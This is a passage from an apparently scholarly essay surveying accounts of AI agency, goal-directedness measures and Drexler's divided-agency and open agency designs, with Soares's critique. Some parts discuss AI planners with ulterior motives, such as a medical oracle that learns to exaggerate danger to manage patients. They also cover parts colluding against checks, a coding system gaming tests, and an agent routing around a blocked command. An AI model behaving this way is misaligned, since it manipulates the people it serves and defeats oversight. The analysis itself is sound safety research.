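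Language models make the difficulty worse. A model's weights do not change while it works, so it looks like one of the trained policies that fail the test. But a model in a loop may learn from an error message that a command no longer works as it did, and try another. This could be described as adapting its policy or as following a fixed policy that always included that response. Abel and colleagues argue that any policy can count as adaptive or as fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour one decides to count. Kenton and colleagues find it easy to classify humans as agents partly because one can tell a human in plain language that the consequences of an action have changed. One can tell a language model too, so it would be hard to classify the human as an agent and the model in a loop as a non-agent for this reason alone.

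### Systems that sustain themselves

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency that fits living things best. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate its three conditions and apply them to language models:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
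- **Normativity.** This process gives the system norms of its own, because some things help it to continue and others threaten it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with the environment and regulates them according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and the membrane around them. That makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it changes direction accordingly. The third condition excludes cases in which something else acts for the system, as when a nurse does exactly what a patient needs but the patient is not acting. Barandiaran and Almendros think metabolism isn't essential, because a self-sustaining network of habits can also support agency, which leaves room in principle for an artificial agent.

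Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models do not meet the conditions for agency. A model lacks individuality because people build and maintain it, and its own activity neither produces nor affects it. Its norms come from an external loss function, and nothing is at stake for it when it gets something wrong. It also mostly reacts to prompts. Adding memory, planning and tools brings it closer to interactional asymmetry, because its own output then shapes what it does next. But these additions give it neither individuality nor norms of its own, so on their account the system is still not an agent.

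*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes to give an AI agent the individuality it lacks through a cryptographic key on a public blockchain, which would keep the agent identifiable over time. The paper accepts that a key provides only individuality, and that a stopping rule imposed from outside would not give the agent norms of its own. Even the individuality is doubtful by the 2009 standard, because a key identifies a system without helping to produce or sustain it.

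Abel and colleagues direct their objection at this account as well. We can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick around the person or around both, and we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Defenders of this account have a better answer than defenders of the causal account. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), the 2009 paper required a system to define its own identity because, if an outside agent drew the system's boundary, something else would have to draw that agent's boundary, and so on without end. A bacterium meets this requirement by making its own membrane. Defenders can also reply that rolling downhill is not a rock's goal, because the rock loses nothing if it fails to roll. The answer is less convincing for the person with the stick, and for any system that only partly maintains itself.

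*A Matter of Time* (2026) also objects that theories based on self-maintenance do not always specify what internal organisation lets a system anticipate events and act selectively. To repair the approach, the paper keeps the idea of self-production and adds an account of how it unfolds over time, which the paper claims yields a primitive form of anticipation.

Gardner and Baulin divide systems similarly but use different terms. They call a system "agential" if it is fully autonomous, produces itself and maintains itself, and they think that arguably only living organisms now qualify. "Agentic" systems give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, usually with only partial autonomy. "Non-agentic" systems are tools that don't give that impression.

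If this view is right, an AI system clearly need not be an agent to have agentic power. Today's coding systems complete long tasks with many dependent steps, and none of them sustains itself as a bacterium does. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models can command themselves and other models, and they warn against dismissing what such systems can do. However, this concept of agency gives little help in deciding which systems to worry about, because it counts a bacterium as an agent but not the world's most capable AI system.

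### Proposals to redefine the word

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that researchers can no longer tell from the word "agent" what a paper is about. At one prominent AI conference, one paper used the word for a hierarchy of language models making medical decisions and another used it for robots trained to play hide and seek. Developers of agent tests each build in their own assumptions, so the results are hard to compare. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

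Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

1. The system has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. Simply turning an input into an output is not enough.
2. It pursues goals through planning and action over several steps, and adapts them to circumstances. Somebody else may set the goals.
3. It keeps and updates a representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions.

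Systems that meet all three differ in degree, such as in how well they learn or how long they stay coherent. Smallville's characters and an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner pass, while simple chatbots and basic classifiers fail. A language model with tools is a borderline case, and whether it passes depends on the implementation. The old stock-control program would probably fail, because it reorders at a fixed level and doesn't plan.

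Some researchers prefer a looser definition because a strict one might exclude useful work. Bent grants that flexibility can help innovation but still wants a minimum standard. Bent's proposal doesn't compete directly with the philosophical accounts, since it avoids the word "agency" and offers only a practical vocabulary. Gardner and Baulin respond more radically to the same confusion, suggesting that AI research should look beyond the agent as its central idea.

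### Verdicts on the four test cases

In the table, a dagger (†) marks an inference from an account's conditions. The other verdicts are those of the account's own authors.

| Account | (a) Model that only answers questions | (b) Same model in a loop with tools and a goal | (c) Small selector | (d) Whole arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires (List) | Open; whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical matter | Probably yes† | Probably no; a simpler explanation is enough† | Probably yes† |
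| Language agents (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | No; it cannot form memories or execute long-term plans | Yes, if the program uses written goals, memories and plans to guide action† | No† | Yes, on the same condition† |
| Causal (Kenton and colleagues) | No, though its training process may be one† | Unclear; depends on what counts as a change of policy† | No, though its training process may be one† | Depends on the variables chosen† |
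| Self-sustaining systems (Barandiaran and Almendros) | No | No | No† | No† |
| Minimum requirements (Bent) | No | Depends on the implementation | Probably no† | Yes, if it has lasting effects and keeps track of its surroundings† |

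## Accounts on which agency depends on how the system is described

In Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the observer chooses the variables, and other accounts leave more up to the observer. On these accounts, calling something an agent means describing it in a certain way, and the same thing may have several good descriptions.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and knowledge of the thing's materials. The design stance relies on the thing's purpose, as when someone expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing how it works. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. People playing chess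 against a computer take this stance when they expect it to protect its queen.

On this view, a thing is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance helps to predict it. Dennett held that anyone may take the stance towards anything, but that how well it predicts is an objective matter. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a falling stone. Somebody who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly.

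A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as its goal-based one, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that picks moves in AlphaGo is more clearly an agent, even when it doesn't search ahead. Its mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. On this view, a model that only turns inputs into outputs can therefore be an agent. List, who prefers the mechanical description of a chess computer, might disagree. The answer depends largely on whether a rule can count as simple if nobody could write it out.

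### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs describes it better than a goal does. The calculation has four steps:

1. List some possible goals and work out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system pursued each one with occasional mistakes.
2. List some mechanical rules and do the same for each of them.
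3. Average the results within each list, giving more weight to the goals or rules that seemed more plausible beforehand.
4. Compare the two averages by Bayes' rule, starting from even odds between agent and device.

A constructed example shows how much depends on the lists. A system in a corridor makes ten moves, nine to the right and one to the left. It might have any of four equally likely goals, one of them to the right and three to the left, and an agent moves the wrong way 10% of the time. The three goals on the left predict these moves so badly that they add almost nothing. The agent list therefore gives the moves a probability of

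0.25 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0097.

If the only device on the other list picks directions at random, that list gives a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The probability that the system is an agent is then 0.0097 / (0.0097 + 0.00098), or about 0.91.

Suppose someone adds a second device, which moves right nine times in ten whatever the corridor contains, and gives it one eighth of the weight on the device list. The probability of "agent" falls to about 0.63. If the device gets a quarter of the weight, the probability falls to 0.48. The probability changes with the list of rival models even though the system's behaviour stays the same.

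Watching for longer would not resolve this either. If the new device has one eighth of the weight and the system keeps moving right nine times in ten, the probability levels off at about two thirds, because the goal and the rule predict the same moves. An experimenter could learn more by moving the goal to the other end of the corridor, since an agent would turn round and the device would not. Some of the dependence on the observer's list therefore arises because the observer watches without intervening. The rest is harder to remove, because a critic can always redescribe the agent as a device that "moves towards wherever the goal is".

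Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid containing four coloured balloons. In this test, a device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. The method classified a system that ran in circles as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at odds of roughly 900 to 1. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. The method gave a random walk a 92% probability of being a device.

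In another run, the system set off towards one balloon and then switched to another. When the list of possible agents included some that change goals, the system was calculated to be much more likely an agent than a device. Without them, a device was the better explanation of the same path. The published results therefore include a case like the constructed example. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the list, and describe the probability as subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

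### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from four properties based largely on the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that checking for any of them requires such a choice.

An agent needs a boundary. For a learning program built on a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers and treat everything else as environment. Moving the boundary can change important properties, including which policy is best. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, so few people would say that the wall acted. In less obvious cases, the answer depends on the choice of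 causal variables. Similarly, whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. These last two points are also objections to the causal test.

The hardest part of describing a system as an agent is deciding which goals to attribute to it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Any behaviour also fits a goal on which every outcome is equally good, because no other behaviour could do better. Observers therefore need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as preferring simple ones.

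Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling them necessary. Speed is meaningful even though it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and physicists can convert one figure into the other. There is no such rule for agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, leave a formal proof to later work, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate they mention is Dennett's principle of choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. That principle would exclude some of their own examples, such as a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock.

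### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A researcher can fix a frame and ask how goal-directed a system is within it, instead of asking whether the system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases such a measure on Dennett's idea. The analyst picks a possible goal and models how systems of every level of skill would pursue it. For each level, the analyst uses the most random behaviour that achieves that much success, without assuming anything else about the system. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's real behaviour than uniform guessing does.

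In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability *p*. The score is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well. The score for a given goal can also fall when the goal becomes easier. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a simulated grid from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell. They explain that when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate aim.

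MacDermott and colleagues say that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing those responses, so they conclude that measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. Anthropic's advisor produces only text, and its score would be meaningless if it were measured against that text. Measuring it against whether the executor finishes the task could be informative, because the advice affects the outcome.

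Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score is objective. In one example, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every route is then equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. This reply is much weaker if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, because zero then means that the mouse's movements provide no evidence about whether it wants cheese. The example does show that a low score cannot prove the absence of a goal, just as a completely paralysed person who wanted a drink would score zero.

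Another example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. If the model includes only where the mouse ends up, both moves have the same value and the formula gives a score of zero. If it also includes the route or the time taken, the score might be higher. This is a case of frame-dependence, but a mild one, because the analyst can state which version they used.

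Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else, but there is always a finer distinction to draw. The same problem arises for a coding system that repairs programs until they pass their tests. Its goal may be to produce working programs or only to pass the tests, and its behaviour will look the same until it meets a faulty test.

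The measure also assumes a single agent whose goals do not depend on what other agents decide. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one walks away, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's decision then depends on the other's, and the computation needed to find a solution grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A system of several models that respond to one another could raise the same difficulty.

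Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system and does not reveal a property of the system. They accept that such scores can be useful, but would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations. Their distinction between a model's fit and a system's properties seems too sharp, because how well a given model predicts a given system is itself a fact, and two researchers who use the same model and variables should get the same score.

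### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something different, which is how far a model uses the abilities it has for the goal it receives. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. In this invented example, random choices produce 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would produce 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. It achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm gain over random choices, so its score is 2/3. A weak model that uses its abilities fully can score 1 on this measure, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure would rate its behaviour as only slightly goal-directed because it is close to random.

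Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing them separately. In a simulated world of three to five blocks, a model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. One task was to stack the two tallest blocks. Another gave the model the blocks' heights and asked it to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of this with measuring. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. They then simulated how well each model would do if it performed every part of a task as well as it had performed that part alone.

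Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but did not take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly enough to make it fully goal-directed.

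The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence against the strongest forms of frame-dependence. If the scores reflected only the researchers' choice of description, there would be no reason to expect similar rankings across tasks. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the property would take hundreds of tasks in many domains. They ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the results may not hold for newer systems. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model trained to finish quickly might score badly because it is pursuing speed.

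Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in grids that it received as text. Its moves got worse when grids were larger or had more walls, but not when the researchers rotated or mirrored them. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

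The researchers also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It produced a blurred map that usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on this map. Many failures may therefore have come from sensible attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map, which an observer who looked only at behaviour could mistake for not pursuing the goal. The 57.9% figure probably overstates how often this happened, because with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will be correct on a blurred map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was 37.4%. The researchers also could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, so they have not shown that the map guides its behaviour.

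In work of this kind, whether a system counts as an agent depends less on the observer, because researchers judge its actions by how the system itself represents the world. The observer still has some influence, since Arghal and colleagues chose what the classifier should detect, such as walls and goals.

### Agency as something people attribute

Some social scientists object to attempts to measure agency. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is relational rather than a property of an individual, and that talk of AI systems with "increasing agency" is nonsensical. On their account, agency comes from social interactions in which people treat something as an agent, and it can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting.

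Timaite and Castelle draw part of their evidence from linguistic anthropology. In some languages, the grammar marks the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell". In languages such as Samoan, anthropologists can use these markers as clues to whom speakers regard as an agent and when. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study by the sociologists Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who talked to a chatbot treated it as an agent and others did not. Anicker and colleagues use the term "social licensing" for the process by which people come to treat an AI system as an agent that can be held to account.

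The argument is also political, because if a company persuades the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product for harm instead of the company. That is a good reason to ask who benefits from the word. Even so, what is inside the system may still matter. Timaite and Castelle's account explains why two people treat the same chatbot differently, but it would not help them predict whether the chatbot will try another command when the first one fails. The tests on language models address that kind of question, and their results do not depend on how the public regards the models.

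### Whether the question is empty

If agency depends on a frame, the question of whether a system must be an agent to exercise agentic power may seem to have no content, because someone who doesn't state a frame can defend either answer. On the loosest frames, anything that produces outputs is an agent, so the answer is trivially yes. On a frame that counts only self-sustaining systems as agents, the answer is no.

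Stating the frame makes the question more substantive, though not always enough. MacDermott and colleagues' formulas imply that a system has a positive score for a goal whenever it achieves that goal more often than random action would. If a positive score is enough to make something an agent, everything with agentic power is an agent. But this standard is very easy to meet. A model that produces text is compared with random text, so almost any competent answer that helped somebody reach a goal would be enough. If an agent must also change its behaviour when the goal moves, as in the corridor, a system could produce large effects through a fixed routine without being an agent.

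A system's effects do not depend on how it is described. If a program deletes a company's database, the data are gone whether an observer calls the program an agent, a device or a tool. Agentic power therefore depends less on description than agency does. It still depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. If an advisor recommended the deletion and an executor carried it out, the observer has to decide whether the advisor, the executor or the pair deleted the data. Attributing agentic power does not, however, require a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

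Descriptions can nonetheless have effects when people act on them. A firm that regards a program as a trustworthy agent may let it sign contracts, which gives the program affordances it lacked before. This is an ordinary causal effect of the firm's belief. It supports Timaite and Castelle's view that attributions matter, but the resulting power is as real as any other.

The choice of description also affects what people prepare for. Suppose a coding system has always saved its work with one command, and an engineer blocks that command. If the engineer describes the system as a device, based on its past behaviour, she would probably expect it to stop. If she describes it as an agent that wants to save its work, she would probably expect it to look for another way. Both descriptions fit everything the system has done so far, but only the second gives the engineer a reason to check what else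 the system can reach.

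## The view that agency can be divided among parts that are not agents

People's idea of an agent comes mostly from humans and other animals, in which wanting, knowing, planning and acting happen in one body. Engineers building an AI system can put these functions in separate programs. Some researchers therefore argue that a system can pursue a goal and have agentic power even if none of its parts is an agent.

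### Four features and four ways to split them

The argument starts from four features that an effective agent needs in some form:

- Goals are what the agent is trying to bring about, such as having a cup of tea.
- Implementation capacity is the ability to act on the world. A tea drinker uses hands and legs.
- Situational awareness is an understanding of whatever matters for the goal, such as where the kettle is.
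- Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that serve the goal, given what the agent knows and can do.

These parts of agency may be inseparable within one person, but people also rely on one another to supply them. The table shows four familiar ways of dividing them between two parties.

| Arrangement | One party supplies | The other party supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | Goals, situational awareness, implementation | Planning | A coach, a therapist, a chatbot that suggests what to do |
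| Planning oracle | Goals, implementation | Situational awareness, planning | A management consultant, a doctor who runs tests and recommends treatment at home |
| Agentic tool | Goals, the main plan, awareness of the wider situation | Implementation, with some local planning and awareness | A voice assistant that books a restaurant, an employee who builds a website to a brief |
| Agent acting for someone else | Goals | Everything else | A doctor treating a patient in a coma, the executor of a will |

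Unlike a planning adviser, which knows only what the client describes, a planning oracle finds out about the situation for itself, so a patient who has no idea what is wrong can still follow its plan. The party following the plan may not even be a full agent. A listed company, for example, has the goal of increasing shareholder value, but its board makes the decisions, and the company then takes formal steps such as appointing a chief executive.

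An agentic tool, unlike a gardener's spade, does some of the thinking for its user. An employee who builds a website for a firm may not understand why the firm wants it, but still has to deal with any difficulties that come up. A patient in a coma contributes the least, since the doctor has to investigate, plan and act. This arrangement most needs a way to keep the doctor's decisions based on the patient's wishes.

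These examples show that the four features can come from different sources, but not that any of those sources can be something other than an agent. Consultants, employees and doctors are all agents with goals of their own, even if they more or less set those goals aside for the job. An argument that the parts need not be agents has to use machines as its examples.

An extended version of the old stock-control program would be such a machine. A text file contains the goal of keeping coffee on the shelf at a reasonable price. One program counts the jars with a camera. A language model receives the goal and the count, and proposes an order. Another program pays for it. Every morning, a scaffold passes messages between these parts. If a supplier fails to deliver, the scaffold includes the failure in its next message to the model, and the model proposes a different supplier.

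This system brings about an outcome over many steps, using tools and changing its methods when they fail, so it has agentic power. But the text file does nothing by itself. The camera program would count jars of anything, and the payment program would pay for any order. The language model would plan to empty the shelf if the file contained that instruction.

### Planning without goals

Of these parts, the language model has the best claim to be an agent, because it chooses the means. The reply is that planning capacity can be a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a description of an action:

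plan = *f*(situation, goal).

A planner receives its goal as an input, so it does not need a goal of its own. Google Maps can plan a route to a hospital or a beach without preferring either. People can also plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner who wants better locks may work out how a burglar would get in, and to do this well she has to set her own wishes aside briefly.

The homeowner still has the goal of keeping burglars out. This difference came up in a discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on whether a system can carry out long tasks without wanting anything. One participant pointed out that he could devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Another answered that this changed the question, because planning without wanting a particular thing is different from planning without wanting anything at all. That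 answer is fair for people, since every known human planner has desires. Google Maps plans routes without desires, so a narrow planner does not need them. Whether a system could plan for any goal without having desires is still an open question.

A human planner may have ulterior motives. For example, a financial adviser who earns commission on one fund may recommend it to every client. Supporters of divided agency accept that an AI planner could have a similar problem. A developer might deliberately give it a motive, or training might produce one by accident, because it may be hard to build a strong general planner without making it somewhat goal-directed.

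An ulterior motive differs from a bias in that it adapts to circumstances. Suppose a route planner sends drivers past the same petrol station wherever they are going. This may be a fixed quirk, like that of a friend who never suggests breaking the law. But if the station closes and the routes shift to pass another branch of the same chain, the planner is behaving as if it were pursuing sales. Fixed quirks make plans worse or more cautious, but they are unlikely to grow into attempts to gain power, because they don't adapt.

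How a planner learns can affect whether it only informs people or also manages them. One suggested planning oracle is a medical system trained on which recommendations led to good outcomes for patients. Patients often ignore advice, and frightened patients are more likely to take their pills, so the system might learn to exaggerate the danger of an illness. Its only goal would be the patients' health, but it would be managing the patients as well as informing them. A planner that learned only to predict the results of treatments would be less likely to learn to exaggerate.

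### AI as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler has applied the idea of divided agency to the whole future of AI. In a 2018 talk in London, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that early writers on advanced AI had little real AI to study and so extrapolated from human thinking. In his 2019 report of the same name, he similarly criticises the habit of treating an advanced AI as the mind of a rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler prefers to look at how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and at what the systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks.

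On this account, agents are one product among many. A company may order a system that pursues a goal over several weeks, or it may order a translator or a program that checks contracts. Very high ability would not turn the translator or the contract checker into an agent. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post reviewing the report, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages and handles multilingual puns with ease but is still a translation app.

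Developers have adapted a small number of large, general models to many tasks, rather than training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, as readers of Drexler's report tended to imagine. In a comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), one reader argued that AI was moving away from Drexler's millions of systems and towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. As evidence, the reader said that GPT-4 was already more unified than one would expect from Drexler's writing.

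This is a good objection to the report as a forecast, but it matters less for the question of agency. A general model can do thousands of jobs without pursuing any of them between requests, and an engineer can use copies of it for separate roles. Drexler answered in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. In his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he presents this as part of an ecosystem of AI systems.

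### The open agency model

Services don't build a factory unless something co-ordinates them. In 2023 Drexler proposed the open agency model as a way to organise them. People supply the goals as prompts, some models write plans, others criticise the plans, and others carry them out. Drexler contrasts this with a unitary agent, a single system that has its own goals, makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out.

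Building a factory is one of the tasks that Drexler thinks suit the model. It might go like this:

1. The managers write a prompt that describes the factory and gives a budget, a deadline and perhaps a sketch of an earlier factory.
2. Several models each write several different plans.
3. Other models look for faults. One checks the costs, and another notices that a site floods. A plan that explains itself poorly is a good candidate for rejection. Most of the plans go no further.
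4. The managers choose one of the remaining plans, with the critics' comments in front of them.
5. Further systems carry out limited jobs, each with its own schedule and budget. One orders the steel and another books the builders.
6. Monitoring systems compare progress with the plan. If the steel is late, the managers ask for revised plans.

A unitary agent may be better at driving a car or playing a board game, where one person would normally do the whole task and decisions follow one another quickly. Drexler thinks a task like building the factory is different because it needs many skills over a long period, and because people want somebody other than the builder to check the work. Merging the planning, construction and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks for little benefit.

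The list describes roles, and Drexler warns against reading it as a list of machines with limited abilities. A very large and capable model could fill any or all of the roles. A planner in an open agency can therefore be as intelligent as its developers can make it, but it lacks the authority to adopt its own plan and the means to carry it out.

The open agency model contains agents, since Drexler calls the systems that carry out the plan "agents" and the managers are plainly agents too. It shows how the part that devises a strategy can be separate from the part that has the goal and from the parts that act. To remove the agents, one would have to replace the managers with a written goal and a rule for choosing between plans, and give each job to something as simple as the payment program in the coffee example.

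Division also has a drawback, because each part needs the information the others have. If a planner has no record of the firm's promise to the neighbours to keep the site quiet, it may schedule drilling at night. Sending all information to every part avoids such mistakes but takes time and computing power, as it does when Anthropic's system gives the advisor the whole transcript. Some features of agency are also hard to separate cleanly. An agent often acts to learn something, as when it surveys a site before deciding where to build, so its awareness of the situation depends on its goals and its ability to act. Parts that developed together will probably work better than parts that were developed separately and combined by an engineer.

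Better scaffolds can reduce the performance lost by dividing the work, for example by giving the parts a shared memory. Triframe, which divides the work much as Drexler's model does, performed comparably to the other scaffolds in METR's comparison, so the loss can be small. But METR's tasks need little outside context, which makes them about the easiest case for a divided system.

Drexler also sees a benefit in making the parts communicate. A plan passed from one part to another must be in a form the next part can use, and people can often read it too. A unitary agent's plan may exist only in its internal activity. This benefit depends on how a developer handles the messages. For example, Anthropic's encrypted advice passes between two separate models, but the developer still can't read it.

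### Responsive agency

Drexler's essays from 2025 onward keep the division into planning, choice, action and assessment but describe the parts differently. In 2023 he described large language models as systems that generate text and do not seek goals. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) credits current AI systems with "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. He denies that, by default, they pursue goals on their own initiative.

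Drexler's newer position is a more plausible description of systems that work through long tasks with tools, but it weakens the claim that the parts are not agents. A system that spends an afternoon repairing a program at someone's request is selecting actions in pursuit of a goal, so under the broad definition it is an agent while it does the work. The newer position therefore supports the claim that the parts need no lasting goals of their own better than it supports the claim that they need no agency.

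Drexler supports this view by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so self-preservation comes before everything else an animal does. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's survival is not part of the score. He thinks AI systems are more like domestic animals, which people bred to be useful.

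Drexler allows for exceptions, which he calls "contingent agency". A language model can learn to pursue power or survival from the human writing it is trained on. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour, and so can a design that maintains a goal over time. Economic pressure may favour systems that behave this way. He argues that these risks come from particular choices, so people can choose differently.

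He remarks that using reinforcement learning to train a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This is a good reply to the claim that such training must create a drive to survive, but it leaves open whether the system has a goal during the game. If training rewards a planner whenever its plans succeed, the planner could slant its advice during a single task even if it has no goals beyond that task.

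Drexler now calls his design a Structured Agency Architecture. He says it deals with some kinds of failure, reduces others and leaves some untouched, and that he has not yet provided detailed designs. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says more about collusion, in which the parts would co-operate towards an improper goal. He expects rival roles, differences in training and limits on communication to disrupt collusion. These safeguards would be harder to provide in a system that used one general model for every role, because the planner and its critic would have had the same training.

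### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that dividing a system removes the hard part of making it safe. In 2022 he wrote imaginary conversations with other researchers, cautioning that they might misrepresent the real people. In one, an "imaginary Eric" proposes splitting AI into separate services, none of which has goals for the future. Soares replies that either the services fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful, and so are irrelevant, or one of them contains so much general intelligence that its developers face the entire problem of controlling it.

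He also objects that, even if the separate services were safe and useful, somebody else would be building an undivided system. He expects that system to improve rapidly and cause a catastrophe before the services could prevent it.

A researcher designing an open agency with mathematical safeguards addressed the dilemma in an online discussion later that year. The researcher accepted that the part of the system that looks for engineering solutions would be extremely capable. A separate procedure would check those solutions against a formal statement of what the system may and may not bring about. The researcher also conceded that the design avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system that humanity could happily defer to forever.

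Another participant thought this set the bar too high. In that participant's view, the central problem is to build a system that gains understanding people don't have, enough to do something impressive in the real world, without killing people. That understanding would have to arise in the stage that builds the design's model of the world, before anything is checked. The participant compared the risk to a shell game in which the dangerous ability is always under a different cup. The researcher answered that the modelling stage would mostly organise science people already understand, and that the faster-than-human ingenuity would go into the engineering, where the checks apply.

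A shorter reply in the same discussion was that Drexler's argument about collusion does not require the parts to have limited intelligence. This agrees with his insistence that roles do not limit competence. He can therefore reject the first half of the dilemma, but he then has to answer the second.

The first half looks weaker than it did in 2022. Systems that separate planning from execution now do long and difficult work, although Soares had much harder tasks in mind. The second half depends on whether a sufficiently strong planner must have goals of its own. Dividing the labour can't settle that, because it restricts what a planner may do with its plans without changing the planner itself. A reliable check would make a planner with ulterior motives less dangerous, but the planner would still be an agent. If Soares is right about very powerful systems, only less powerful ones can have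 agentic power without any part being an agent.

### The whole as an agent

Even if no part is an agent, the coffee system as a whole still selects actions in pursuit of a goal, and it finds another supplier when the first one fails. It is therefore an agent on the broad definition. It is also an agent on Dennett's approach, since "it keeps coffee on the shelf" predicts its orders well, and on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, if the written goal guides its orders.

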